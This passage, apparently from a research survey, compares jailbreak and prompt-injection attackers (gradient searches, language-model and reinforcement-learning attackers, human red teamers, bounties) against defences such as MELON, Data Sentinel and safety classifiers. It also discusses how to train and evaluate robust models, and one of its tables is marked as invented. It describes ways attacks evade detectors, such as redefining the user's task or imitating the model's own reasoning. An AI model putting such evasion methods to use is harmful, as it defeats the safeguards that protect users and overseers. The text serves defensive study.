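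Nikolić and colleagues had found that the tax stayed about as high on a 405-billion-parameter Llama as on much smaller ones. The two studies may disagree because they used different attacks. Of the 28 jailbreaks in the newer study, 19 hide the request in a cipher, which weak models often fail to decode. None uses a language model to rewrite the request, as PAIR does, so we can't tell from it whether PAIR's very large tax has also shrunk.

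Both studies use harmless questions, apart from the rewording for Claude 3.5 Haiku. A model that deliberately gives wrong answers to dangerous requests probably would not do so on these questions, so the tax on dangerous requests could be higher. Even so, Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to count on the tax when arguing that a model is safe to release. The strongest attack they tested, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only 2%.

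### When a wrong goal overstates or understates risk

A proxy overstates risk when attackers can satisfy it without doing harm, for example by triggering false alarms, repeating marker words or eliciting useless answers. It understates risk when attackers can do harm without satisfying it, for example by eliciting a harmful answer that begins with a refusal. More search makes the overstatement worse, because the attacker moves towards whatever scores most easily. It doesn't fix the understatement, because the attacker has no incentive to find harmful attacks that earn no reward.

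The same proxy can both overstate and understate risk. A judge that scores alarming language as harmful will overstate the risk from an attacker that provokes such language, and will miss harmful instructions written in a calm tone.

Overstating risk can distort training. A defender that loses points for harmless replies may learn to refuse harmless requests. Rewarding the attacker for gibberish, which Paulus and colleagues warn against, would teach the defender little about disguised requests.

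The error in the measured risk can also change direction during training. At first, the attacker finds replies that the judge wrongly labels harmful, so the measured risk is too high. But the defender trains on the same labels, so it may learn to write replies that the judge wrongly labels safe. The measured risk then falls further than the real risk. Self-RedTeam is vulnerable to this because WildGuard scores both sides. Grading the finished model with a different judge helps only if the two judges make different mistakes, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that judges often agreed with one another and disagreed with people.

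### What real attackers want

An average success rate describes an attacker who has many requests and values each equally. Someone with one question cares only about that question and can try a different method after each failure. Someone who wants to sell or share a jailbreak needs a single method that works on nearly every request. If a method has an independent 50% chance of working on each request, it has only about a 0.1% chance of working on ten requests in a row.

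Developers sometimes test for such universal jailbreaks directly. In one experiment in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), classifiers that screen a model's inputs and outputs reduced jailbreak success against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to less than 5%, and no single way of transforming the prompts got the model to answer all ten test questions. By 2026, Boundary Point Jailbreaking had evaded Anthropic's newer classifiers on 92 to 100% of 25 harmful biology prompts.

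The attacker's aim also determines how much the jailbreak tax matters. A weaker answer hurts a fraudster less than someone following a technical procedure, because a scam email with a clumsy sentence may still make money, while one wrong step can ruin the procedure.

AdvGame and Self-RedTeam reward the attacker for provoking a refusal, although a jailbreaker gains nothing from having their own request refused. Provoking a refusal is a plausible aim for prompt injection, since a competitor or vandal could hide text in a web page to stop other people's agents from working.

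AI companies' reports on misuse of their own services are the most direct evidence about which of these aims are common. But the reports cover only what a company detected and chose to publish, so they are less likely to include careful attackers or anyone who runs an open model on their own hardware. The reports can show that people pursue an aim, but not what share of attackers do.

Red-teaming contests are a poorer guide to attackers' goals, because the organisers set the aim. Nasr and colleagues paid $200 for the shortest successful prompt on each challenge, but few criminals care about prompt length.

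### What the attacker knows

Cryptographers have long assumed that an attacker knows how a system works and lacks only the key, because a leaked key is easier to replace than a leaked design. Similarly, in the earlier game with two filters, the defender can safely announce that it tosses a coin, as long as the attacker never sees the result.

MELON, a defence against prompt injection, runs an agent a second time with a different task and looks for actions that appear in both runs. Nasr and colleagues' attack succeeded 95% of the time when the attacker knew this design, because the attacker could then write instructions that apply only to the first run. Keeping the design secret lowered the success rate only to 76%.

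Data Sentinel asks a detector model to repeat a secret key and ignore the incoming text, and treats a failure to repeat the key as a sign of injected instructions. Nasr and colleagues gave their attacker a description of the method and a score that partly reflected how likely the detector was to repeat the key. The attacker learned to redefine the user's task without triggering the detector. It got the protected model to do the wrong task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as it did with no defence. A real attacker would not normally see that score, so this test assumes more knowledge than many attackers have.

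Hiding scores gives limited protection, because attackers can produce their own. An attacker who learns only whether each attempt succeeded can't tell which failures came close, and has to guess what to try next. Nasr and colleagues therefore had a second language model read the agent's responses and rate each attempt from 1 to 10. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) showed that an automated attack can succeed even when it learns only whether the system flagged each query.

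Their attack triggers many flags along the way, which gives a company the chance to intervene. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failure leads to a ban with probability q. The chance of success before a ban is

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\,q}.$$

With p at 1% and q at 10%, the attacker's chance of success is about 9%. With ten accounts, the chance rises to 62%, unless the company links them. Tests that let an attacker fail hundreds of times without consequence therefore overstate the risk to a closely monitored service.

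Attackers who use prompt injection often get even less feedback. Someone who hides instructions in a web page may never see how a stranger's agent responds. But if the agent is a public product, they can practise on it from their own account, with their own files as the target, and publish the page only when the attack works.

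## Gradient attacks, language-model attackers and human red teamers compared

A chatbot's user sees only its replies, a gradient attack needs the model's weights, and a company's own red team may see the scores its safety filters give each attempt. To find out which attacker is strongest, researchers would have to give them all the same knowledge and budget, but human hours, queries and GCG steps have no common unit. Most studies that test different attackers against the same defence equalise neither knowledge nor budget.

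The ranking of attacks can also change with the defence. When Paulus and colleagues tested Qwen, GCG succeeded more often than PAIR against the original model and the AdvGame version, but less often against the Self-RedTeam version.

### Twelve defences and four kinds of attack

The broadest comparison is *The Attacker Moves Second*, which Nasr and colleagues released in October 2025 and published at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. They attacked twelve defences using gradients, reinforcement learning, search and human red teaming, choosing the methods they thought most likely to work against each defence. They used both search and human red teaming on eight defences and reinforcement learning on the other four, one of which they also attacked with gradients. Because the methods varied between defences, the results are only weak evidence about which attack is best, though they are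 strong evidence that the defences fail.

The search attack is a genetic algorithm that creates new attacks from earlier ones. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reads a sample of past attempts and their results, then writes eight new versions at a time. To keep the attempts varied, the algorithm keeps several separate populations and stores the best attempt for each combination of length and diversity. It can use up to 800 queries per task.

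The table gives success rates in percent on 80 tasks from AgentDojo. The fixed attack is one of the benchmark's standard templates.

| Defence | What it does | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30 | 100 | 75 |
| Spotlighting | Marks the text the agent should trust | 28 | 99 | 47 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | 21 | 95 | 69 |
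| Protect AI | Detects injections | 15 | 90 | 81 |
| PromptGuard | Detects injections | 26 | 94 | 75 |
| PIGuard | Detects injections | 0 | 71 | 49 |
| Model Armor | Detects injections | 28 | 90 | 56 |
| MELON | Compares two runs of the agent | 0 | 89 | 71 |

The fixed template never worked against GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, but the search succeeded on 75% of tasks when the model had no defence. The choice of model mattered more than most of the defences, since undefended GPT-5 Mini resisted the search better than Gemini did with any defence except PIGuard. But PIGuard also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed from 74% to 39%.

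The search attack received the detectors' verdicts and confidence scores, which a real attacker would rarely see. The Protect AI figures leave out tasks in which the detector removed the secret the attacker was after, so the apparent rise from 75% to 81% on GPT-5 Mini does not mean the detector helped the attacker.

Meta SecAlign, the eighth defence in this group, is a version of Llama 3.3 70B. Its developers had reported a 2% attack success rate. Nasr and colleagues measured 5% with their fixed template and 96% with the search. The defence training slowed the attacker a little. Successful searches typically needed 37 queries against Meta SecAlign, compared with 14 against the original Llama. Most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, well before the limit.

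Reinforcement learning broke the remaining four defences. It succeeded in every case tested against StruQ, which trains a model to keep instructions separate from data. The successful attacks mostly imitated system-level instructions. Its success rate on HarmBench was 100% against Circuit Breakers and 98% against RPO, which adds a protective passage to the prompt. The attacker evaded Data Sentinel by redefining the user's task.

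This attacker also had more information than a chatbot user would. It received the methods section of the paper that introduced each defence, and its score depended on the probability the target assigned to the desired output. A developer could reasonably use such an attacker to look for weaknesses, but its success rate does not predict how often chatbot users will succeed.

### Why gradient attacks struggle with text

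RPO was the only defence tested against two automated attacks. GCG succeeded on 96% of requests, almost as many as the reinforcement-learning attack, but the two were not limited to the same number of queries. At its standard settings, GCG runs the target about 256,000 times per request. The reinforcement-learning attacker sends 160 prompts per request in each round of training, so it would need about 1,600 rounds to match that.

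Despite this near tie, Nasr and colleagues advise testers to prefer attacks that work directly on text. Gradients poorly predict the effect of changing a word, and altered embeddings often stop working when rounded to tokens. Gradient attacks also need a lot of tuning, and skilled people have routinely outperformed them.

The ranking was reversed for image classifiers, where gradient searches needed little compute and broke defences far more effectively than any person could by hand. Researchers came to rely on these searches as tests. Nasr and colleagues argue that researchers then treated language models as if they were image classifiers, which made weak defences look strong. They think attacking language models is more like ordinary computer security, where people find most new attacks with the help of software.

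Their low opinion of gradient attacks rests mainly on this history, since they ran only one such attack against one defence. The attacks may have been weak partly because of how researchers set them up. GCG's success against circuit breakers rose more than tenfold when Geisler and colleagues changed its objective, and *Claudini* showed that AI agents can make gradient attacks much stronger.

### Many people against one search

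Nasr and colleagues also compared people with the search attack on 29 scenarios that both attempted. Each scenario combined an AgentDojo task with a particular defence and model. In every scenario, at least one person succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69%.

The comparison favors the humans, because their figure combines the best results of a large group, usually somewhat fewer than 500 people per scenario, while the search had one run without restarts. If each run had an independent 69% chance of success in every scenario, at least one of three runs would succeed in 97% of scenarios. Some scenarios are harder than others, so three runs would probably achieve less. Still, Nasr and colleagues expect restarts to help significantly, because the results varied a lot from run to run.

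The gap almost disappears when the search is compared with individual people. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than it. This comparison is still rough, because people put more effort into some scenarios than others.

As a group, people also needed fewer queries than the search. But this measure favours people, who may think for a long time before sending a query. Measuring hours would favour the search instead. The two sides also had different information. Participants did not know whether a defence was in place, but they could watch the agent's reasoning and actions.

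The contest's success rates per submission are even harder to interpret. For each defence, the organisers ran the same task with and without it. The table gives, for some of the models, the percentage of submissions that succeeded.

| Defence | Model | Without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.8 | 43.7 |
| PromptGuard | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.3 | 23.8 |
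| Protect AI | Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 12.8 | 32.5 |
| MELON | Gemini 2.5 Pro, with reasoning | 11.1 | 0.4 |

A detector that only blocks text cannot make the same submission more likely to succeed. Participants must therefore have sent better attacks to the defended agents, perhaps because they reused prompts that had worked on the undefended ones. Beginners who try many weak prompts also lower the average success rate. Even a low success rate is weak evidence that a defense is secure, since participants still produced 69 successful injections against MELON.

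### Human skill and several turns

The best-known evidence that people outperform automated jailbreaks comes from *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024). Experienced red teamers attacked four defended models through a chat window. The first person had 30 minutes for each of 240 HarmBench requests. A second person started from scratch if the first had only partly succeeded, and a third could try if a reviewer rejected the result. The researchers also ran six automated attacks at their default settings, each limited to a single turn.

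The table gives success rates in percent. All four defences build on Llama 3 8B. LAT is latent adversarial training, and DERTA trains a model to refuse even after it has begun a harmful reply. CYGNET is a closed model from Gray Swan, and its automated results come from its developers' own tests.

| Attacker | Circuit breakers | LAT | DERTA | CYGNET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, any number of turns | 51.7 | 75.4 | 87.9 | 70.4 |
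| At least one automated attack | 8.3 | 10.0 | 68.3 | 0.0 |
| PAIR | 5.4 | 5.8 | 29.6 | 0.0 |
| GCG | 2.9 | 2.9 | 35.0 | 0.0 |

Against LAT and CYGNET, human red teamers succeeded on more than 70% of requests, while no single automated attack exceeded 6%. CYGNET also appeared safer than circuit breakers under automated attack, but human red teamers broke CYGNET more often.

Human red teamers also did better than automated attacks against unlearning, a defence that tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model instead of teaching it to refuse. They were given 43 biology questions and a total of 240 hours, with no 30-minute limit. Their success rate at recovering answers was 25.6 percentage points higher than that of the six automated attacks combined, although they had no technical background in biosecurity. They found the task harder than ordinary jailbreaking.

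Li and colleagues warn against treating the study as a direct comparison of human and automated attacks. Human red teaming cost orders of magnitude more, and the grading differed slightly. The human red teamers could also hold a conversation with the model and change the randomness of its replies, but two of the automated attacks had access to the model's weights, which the humans lacked.

About 92% of the successful human jailbreaks on HarmBench took more than one turn, but a single turn might also have worked, because the red teamers had no reason to limit themselves to one. Li and colleagues suggest giving people only a single turn, which would help separate the effect of using human attackers from the effect of allowing multiple turns.

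Later attacks on circuit breakers provide indirect evidence. The table combines HarmBench results from three studies that used different judges, budgets and sets of requests.

| Attack on circuit breakers | Year | Turns | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 2024 | One | 2.9% |
| GCG with a reward for the whole answer | 2025 | One | 23% |
| Red teamers | 2024 | Usually several | 51.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 2025 | One | 100% |

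The reinforcement-learning attacker reached a 100% success rate with single prompts, so breaking this defence required neither a person nor a conversation. However, the attacker had access to output probabilities and a description of the defence, which the red teamers lacked.

Automated attackers can also benefit from multi-turn conversations. Against Self-RedTeam, the multi-turn attack X-Teaming succeeded far more often than PAIR, although X-Teaming also used strong attacking models. Much of the 2024 gap between human and automated attacks may therefore have arisen because the automated attacks were limited to one turn and searched too little, rather than because of a uniquely human ability. The available results don't show how much each cause contributed.

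### Bounty hunters and an automated red team

Anthropic has tested its safety classifiers with bug bounties, which pay outsiders for the weaknesses they report. The results offer a human baseline for automated attackers. VentureBeat's *Anthropic claims new AI security method blocks 95% of jailbreaks* describes an early programme in which nearly 185 people spent about 3,000 hours over two months attacking Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning a single one that got the model to answer all ten forbidden questions.

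Anthropic then opened a demo version to the public from 3 to 10 February 2025. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats. The challenge had eight levels, each with a question related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Four teams passed every level and earned $55,000 between them. One used a universal jailbreak, another used a nearly universal one, and the other two combined several jailbreaks.

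That is almost 900 chats per participant and about 75,000 per winning team. Pooling the results would count this as a human success, even though nearly everyone failed. The two events used different questions and rules, so they do not show whether the public was better at finding jailbreaks than the invited group. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) describes another invite-only bounty that ended that May, after which the participants moved to Claude Opus 4.

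According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company set a goal in February 2026 of developing an internal method that could find jailbreaks at least as well as all of its bounty participants combined. The method would probably involve significant automation. The deadline was January 2027, and Anthropic met the goal in October 2026.

Anthropic (2026) compared an automated system with human submissions on eight questions from bounties on its biological-weapons classifiers. Testing each question against three generations of classifiers made 24 pairs. The automated system beat the best human submission in 23 pairs and equalled it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, compared with weeks to months of bounty time. Pooling favoured the human side, since only its best submission counted, but the time limits were not equal and the automated side could run many attackers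 at once.

Anthropic published a technical account of the system, Anvil, in November. According to 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese news report on that account, Anvil runs several independent Claude sessions in parallel. Each session talks to the protected model over several turns and adjusts its requests based on the replies. Researchers can suggest starting strategies, such as splitting a request across turns or writing in another language.

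In one of the biology bounties, people spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks. They found a serious jailbreak for one of the eight questions and weaker ones for three others. Anvil's jailbreaks were also more severe on average when both sides had sent the same number of requests, so its lead did not come only from sending more. This comparison does not control for computing or working time.

People still tried a wider range of strategies than Anvil. Claude sorted samples of attacks from both sides into 54 strategies. Both sides used 30 of them, only people used 18, and only Anvil used 6. Anvil had the higher average score on 21 of the shared strategies, and its six unique strategies had a median score of 0.65, compared with 0.38 for the 18 that only people used. A developer who trained a defence only on Anvil's attacks would therefore give it stronger examples but could leave out a third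 of the strategies. The gap may be smaller than this, because a strategy missing from a sample may still appear elsewhere in the records.

Anvil was clearly more efficient than experts in a test of a different kind of failure, in which a model reveals hidden reasoning that Anthropic tries to keep private. The experts needed about 102,200 requests to find the first substantial leak, while Anvil needed 435. A single first success depends partly on luck, but within the number of requests the experts needed, Anvil had succeeded on at least 38 of 76 tasks. The worst leaks each side found were about equally serious.

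In cybersecurity, the attacker had to get a protected model to complete a whole hacking task in a simulated environment without triggering the classifiers. In one such test, two outside expert teams used more than 225 hours and 42,000 requests without finding a universal jailbreak for Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5. In another comparison, experts attempted 22 of 24 task-model combinations and reported success on 11. Anvil succeeded on all 24, taking between 0.5 and 3.5 hours to first succeed on each.

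The comparison with the most closely matched budgets was between two automated systems. Anvil completed 118 of 124 cybersecurity tasks, and Anthropic's previous best system completed 75 with a similar attack budget. The older system could rewind a conversation and try again, but it lacked tools for probing the classifiers' scores and exploring complicated strategies. An automated attacker's success therefore depends heavily on its tools, and one system's result is weak evidence of what automation in general can do.

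Classifier scores are also an insider's advantage, because outsiders normally learn only whether the system blocked them. Another advantage is that Anthropic could switch off the attacking model's own safeguards. 智东西 reports that these safeguards, when left on, blocked up to 97% of red-teaming sessions, most of them at the first request. Anvil also tended to succeed more often when it ran on a stronger Claude model, as the capability-gap results of Panfilov and colleagues would suggest. An outsider with a weaker or more restricted model would probably succeed less often.

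### The ranking by task and date

In prompt injection tests in 2025, a large group of people outperformed one run of a search attack, and the best individual did only slightly better than the search. This comparison leaves out reinforcement learning because Nasr and colleagues did not run it on the same AgentDojo scenarios. In 2024, people were far more successful than ready-made automated attacks at jailbreaking defended open models. By 2025, a trained attacker had a higher success rate than people on one of the same defences, though it also had more information.

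In 2026, Anthropic's own agent was better than bounty participants at jailbreaking the company's classifiers. The agent is a good choice for finding weaknesses before release, when the developer can give it the access it needs. People are still useful for finding strategies that the agent does not try. Gradient attacks are most relevant to models with public weights, where an attacker can run them in private. A ranking based on the original GCG now understates their strength.

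Real attackers can combine people and programs, but these comparisons mostly treat them as alternatives. The experts reported eleven cybersecurity successes, and in nine of them they had used another model with weaker safeguards, or none, to write or run part of the attack. Anthropic did not count those nine because its rule required the protected model to carry out every step. The rule makes sense for measuring how well one model's safeguards work, but it is too narrow as an attacker model because a criminal has no reason to use only the protected model.

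## Measuring and reducing the mismatch

A developer cannot train against the exact mix of people and programs that will attack a released model, but it can measure how well a defence built for one attacker works against others and use the results to choose how to broaden the training.

### Testing every defender against every attacker

Researchers can measure the mismatch by training several copies of one model, each against a different attacker but with the same harmless data and the same amount of compute. Every attacker then attacks every trained copy, with the same judge and the same budget. The attackers must search for new attacks on each copy, because replaying old attack strings mostly tests whether the model has learned those strings. The researchers exclude at least one family of attacks from all training.

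The numbers in this table are invented. They are attack success rates, in percent, on 200 harmful requests with 100 attempts at each, except in the last column, which shows the share of harmless requests that each copy refuses.

| Trained against | Suffixes | Rewrites | Conversations (held out) | Harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffixes | 5 | 60 | 70 | 8 |
| Rewrites | 45 | 10 | 40 | 12 |
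| Both | 10 | 15 | 35 | 25 |

The on-diagonal score is the success rate of the attacker used in training, which is 5% for the first copy and 10% for the second. For the third, which trained against two attackers, the fair equivalent is the higher of the two rates, 15%. The suffix-trained copy has the best on-diagonal score but the worst held-out score, 70%. The gap of 65 points roughly measures how much its training attacker misled the developer. The highest success rates in the three rows are 70%, 45% and 35%. AdvGame's defender on Qwen had a similar gap, since GCG broke it more than twice as often as its own training attacker did.

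The largest number in a row may understate how often a persistent attacker succeeds, because someone who fails with one method can try another. The share of requests on which at least one attack works lies between that number and the sum of all three. For the third copy, the range is 35% to 60%, so testers should record which attacks worked on each request.

A measured rate of 35% also has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points either way with 200 requests, and about 15 with the 40 requests that many of the studies above used. The table covers only one budget. Plotting success against the number of attempts shows whether a defence stops attacks or only delays them, and whether the ranking of two defences changes as the attacker makes more attempts.

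### Over-refusal and lost usefulness

The third copy has the best held-out score but refuses a quarter of all harmless requests. That score may mean little, because refusing some topics at random could achieve it too. As a crude comparison, suppose the developer takes the rewrite-trained copy and makes it refuse one topic in eight, chosen at random, however the user words the request. Its held-out score would fall from 40% to 35%, matching the third copy's, and its refusals of harmless requests would rise from 12% to 23%, slightly below the third copy's. The third copy would do better only in the worst case, because suffixes would still succeed against the modified copy 39% of the time.

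A single test of over-refusal can be misleading. After Paulus and colleagues trained their Llama defender, its score for answering XSTest's harmless prompts rose from 84% to 88%, but it answered far fewer of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks. General ability should be tested separately. When the same researchers trained Llama with Self-RedTeam's public code, its score on Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended answers, fell from 33.6 to 13.6. Training Llama with AdvGame instead raised the score from 33.6 to 41.0.

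For prompt injection, testers also need to know whether an agent under attack finishes the user's task. In tests by He and colleagues on Qwen3 4B, a standard injection that tells the agent to ignore its earlier instructions never succeeded against PromptGuard, a filter that discards suspicious material. With the filter but no attack, the agent completed 64% of its tasks, about as many as without the filter. Under that attack, it completed only 20%, compared with 46% for the unprotected agent, because the filter discarded the data along with the injection.

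### Held-out and unforeseen attacks

Defences sometimes score well on attacks held out of training. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a jailbreak defence that selects and rescales a few of a model's attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens. It rejected 96.6% of attacks on average when trained on plain harmful requests, human-written jailbreaks and GCG strings together, and 96.4% when trained on plain requests alone. Training on GCG strings alone gave 97.2%, and training on human-written jailbreaks alone gave 98.3%. Over-refusal stayed between 10% and 11.5% in all four cases. Perhaps the model could already recognise harmful requests in disguise and the method only strengthened its response. The result is evidence that a narrow training attacker does not always produce a narrow defence, although an average can hide one attack that works well.

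The choice of what to hold out for testing matters. *GPT-Red* describes OpenAI's trained attacker of the same name, which mainly writes prompt injections. It also reports tests of GPT-5.6, a model trained on that attacker's attacks. OpenAI trained on the weaker half of one set of attacks and tested on the stronger half. It also held out a dataset from each area of use, such as web search, and the whole area of agentic coding. GPT-5.6 resisted more than 50% of the attacks in each of these tests and 89% in the best. The tests vary the difficulty and the setting, but their attacks seem to come largely from the same attacker. GPT-5.6 also resisted every human-written attack from a 2025 competition, once OpenAI had corrected one grading error. Those attacks came from different attackers, but the competitors wrote them before GPT-5.6 existed and could not adjust them to it.

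Testers choose the attack families they hold out of training from published work, so their tests cannot include attacks that nobody has thought of. Suppose a defence resists ten held-out families. Even on the generous assumption that these are a random sample of all the families attackers might use, the tester can be 95% confident only that fewer than 26% of families would break it. With three families, the limit is 63%. Attackers also do not choose families at random, and will put their effort into whichever one works.

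Some attacks fall outside every column because they do not target the model's judgement. Anthropic's 2026 follow-up to *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that bugs in the surrounding software sometimes worked as jailbreaks. Even a perfect classifier cannot catch text that bypasses it because of a configuration error.

### Training against several attackers

The obvious remedy is to train against more than one attacker. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) compared two ways of doing this for image classifiers. Both run every attack on every training image. The average strategy trains on all the resulting images, while the maximum strategy trains only on the one with the highest loss. The average strategy suits a defender who expects a mixture of attacks, and the maximum strategy suits a defender who expects attackers to choose the best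 attack for each image.

The CIFAR-10 experiments used one attack that changes every pixel slightly and another that can change a few pixels a lot. A classifier trained only on the first attack classified 16.4% of images correctly when the attacker could choose either. Training only on the second gave 53.1%, the average strategy 59.4% and the maximum strategy 61.1%. If training against both attacks had not reduced accuracy against either one, the figure could have reached 66.2%, which is the lower of the two accuracies that the single-attack classifiers achieved against the attacks they were trained on.

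They also proved that the conflict can be unavoidable. In their example, an input has one feature that usually reveals the correct label and many others that are each weakly correlated with it. One attack concentrates its change on the strong feature and reverses it. The other changes all the weak features slightly, which reverses their combined signal. A classifier can rely on the strong feature or the weak ones, but either choice leaves it vulnerable to one of the attacks. No classifier in this example can have an average error below 50% across the two attacks, which is no better than guessing. Real images are less extreme, and nobody has shown that requests to a chatbot behave this way.

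Two further results show that a classifier trained against a list of attacks may not resist attacks outside it. Tramèr and Boneh let an attacker combine a small rotation and shift of the image with a small change to every pixel, each at reduced strength. Accuracy fell from 65.7% against either attack alone to 56.0% against the combination. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a classifier trained on three gradient-based attacks seemed to resist them but was right only about half the time against attacks that used no gradients. Its apparent resistance came partly from training having made the gradients uninformative. A test attacker should therefore differ from the training attackers in both the changes it may make and how it searches for them.

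The computing needed grows in proportion to the number of attacks. Montasser and colleagues point out that the theory handles several strategy sets easily, because a learner with a perfect attack procedure for each set can call them in turn. In practice, each call requires another search. The closest equivalent for language models is MixAT, which gave broader protection but also led to more refusals of harmless requests.

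### Growing a population

A fixed list of attackers covers only the attacks its developer anticipated. The double oracle algorithm from game theory expands the list as it runs. It starts with a few attacks and a few defences, builds a table of the loss for each pairing, and finds a Nash equilibrium of that small game. It then computes each side's best response, among all its available strategies, to the other's equilibrium mixture. The algorithm adds these responses to the table and repeats the process until neither side can improve. If both sides have finitely many strategies, the process must stop, and in a zero-sum game the defender then has a minimax strategy for the full game.

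The algorithm needs only a few steps on the earlier example with two attacks and one training budget. The developer starts with readable prompts and the defence p = 1, which puts all the effort into them, and expects a loss of 0.10. The attacker's best response is to switch to token strings, which raises the loss to 0.60. The difference of 0.50 directly measures the mismatch. The developer's best response to token strings is p = 0. With both attacks and both defences in the table, the developer's equilibrium strategy is to pick p = 1 with probability 0.583 and p = 0 otherwise. The expected loss is then 0.39 against either attack, which equals the minimax loss found earlier. Neither side can do better with a strategy outside the table, so the algorithm stops.

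Policy-space response oracles extend the idea to games in which nobody can compute a best response exactly. They use reinforcement learning to train each new player against a mixture of the opponents found so far. This makes the stopping rule much less reliable, because an attacker that finds no improvement may be facing a strong defence or may just be poorly trained. The Go program that went through nine rounds of training shows why caution is needed, since it still lost to a newly trained attacker.

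OpenAI trained its attacker against a population of defenders without calculating an equilibrium. In early runs with a single defender, the attacker often collapsed onto a narrow class of attacks. Training against several defenders that resisted different attacks gave it an incentive to probe for each one's weakness. In one run against nine frozen defenders, attacks that worked on one did not always work on the other eight. When OpenAI trained the attacker against a fixed defender, the resulting attacker worked well mainly against that defender and worse against others.

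Few developers could copy this at full scale, because the run used about as much computing as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. The defenders were varied, but they all faced the same attacker, so none of them would have practised against an approach that the attacker never tried.

### Updating after release

Attackers have unlimited time to study a defence that never changes. In *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026), the multi-turn attack X-Teaming succeeded on 50% of HarmBench requests against an undefended agent, and on 39.9% and 35.2% against agents that each had a different fixed defence. If developers can see successful attacks, they can retrain on them and rely less on guesses about what attackers will do.

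Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested how well a developer can defend against an attack strategy after seeing one example of it. They took one successful jailbreak from each of six strategies and had a language model write 1,000 variations per strategy, aimed at other harmful requests. They then used these variations to retrain a classifier that screens inputs. Averaged over three models, attack success fell by 99.6% on new attacks with the same strategies and by 93.6% on altered versions, such as Morse code in place of a simpler cipher. Across both kinds of test, the success rate was about 12% when they trained on the original examples alone and 1.3% with the variations. Refusals of ordinary queries rose only slightly, partly because the researchers set the classifier's threshold to keep them steady. However, the researchers chose the altered versions themselves,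 and the tests did not include a search for new attacks that could get past the updated classifier.

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar process in a commercial product, a 1.7-billion-parameter classifier that the Chinese security company Sangfor uses to screen chatbot traffic. For each new way of disguising harmful requests, staff supply a description and at least 30 examples. Language models turn these into rewriting rules and apply them to equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, so that the classifier does not simply learn to block the style. A round produces about 4,000 training examples and takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff work. The manual process it replaced took 40 to 90 hours. In two months, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats without staff having to take over.

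Harmful topics that the classifier has never met are harder to notice, because the wording looks ordinary. The system therefore scores each conversation x by its distance from the training data:

$$s(x)=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{x'\in N(x)}\big(1-\cos(\phi(x),\phi(x'))\big),$$

where φ turns text into a vector and N(x) contains the ten nearest training examples. Conversations that score higher than 99% of the training data go into clusters, and staff look at a cluster once it has 30 members. An attacker who needs only a few successes may never fill one. New disguises don't go through this detector at all. Staff collect them from customers, internal red teams, research papers and security forums.

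Finding the attack may therefore take longer than fixing it. Suppose people use a new jailbreak 50 times a day, and the company takes ten days to notice it and seven more to repair it. People will have used it 850 times by then. Cutting the repair to one day lowers the total to 550, while noticing the jailbreak after one day, with the same seven-day repair, lowers it to 400. Peng and colleagues add that a fast repair is not enough where one harmful answer can do great damage. It works best when an attacker needs many exchanges, or when people try a jailbreak on minor requests before dangerous ones.

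Retraining on new attacks could also make a classifier forget old ones. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) reports little forgetting over a series of updates, with performance on earlier material varying by about 0.4 percentage points.

Changing the main model is slower than changing a classifier beside it, because new attacks usually have to wait for the next training run. OpenAI has trained every production model since GPT-5.2 on attacks from successively stronger versions of its attacker. The training settings include emails, web pages and the screenshots that a browser agent such as ChatGPT Atlas uses to navigate. One type of injection imitates the model's own reasoning, so that the model mistakes the attacker's plan for its own. GPT-5.1 resisted it 5.2% of the time and GPT-5.6 95.9%, though the two models differ in more than this training. When the trained attacker replaced people in a repeat of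 the 2025 competition's scenarios, attacks on GPT-5.6 succeeded less than 4% of the time.

### Keeping the test fair

The attacker in that last test was GPT-Red, which had also written attacks for GPT-5.6's training. An attacker is arguably no longer an independent test once a developer has trained on its output. The defender may have learned that attacker's habits, in which case a low success rate would be weak evidence that other attackers would fail too.

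A developer can fairly check for search error by using the same training method to train a new attacker from scratch against the finished model. Researchers found the remaining weaknesses in the Go programs this way. GPT-Red, by contrast, had learned its skills against models up to GPT-5.5, though it could query GPT-5.6 and revise its attacks. Even a retrained attacker reveals little about set error, because it has the same limits as the original on what it may write and where it may place the text. To check for set error, the developer needs human attackers or attackers built by someone else.

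Fixed benchmarks are an even weaker substitute. *DARWIN* (2026) reports that a classifier trained continuously against an evolving attacker caught 95.0% of unsafe inputs on average across nine benchmarks. That is a good result on other people's data, but benchmark prompts cannot change in response to the classifier.

Bug bounties and outside red teams supply new attackers, and Anthropic's 2026 follow-up recommends regular human red teaming because developers can overfit to synthetic tests. Developers need a continuing supply of new attackers because every attack they fix becomes training data. Anthropic's automated red team makes new searches easier to run, but the attacks it finds also become training data once fixed, so it has to keep finding new ones.

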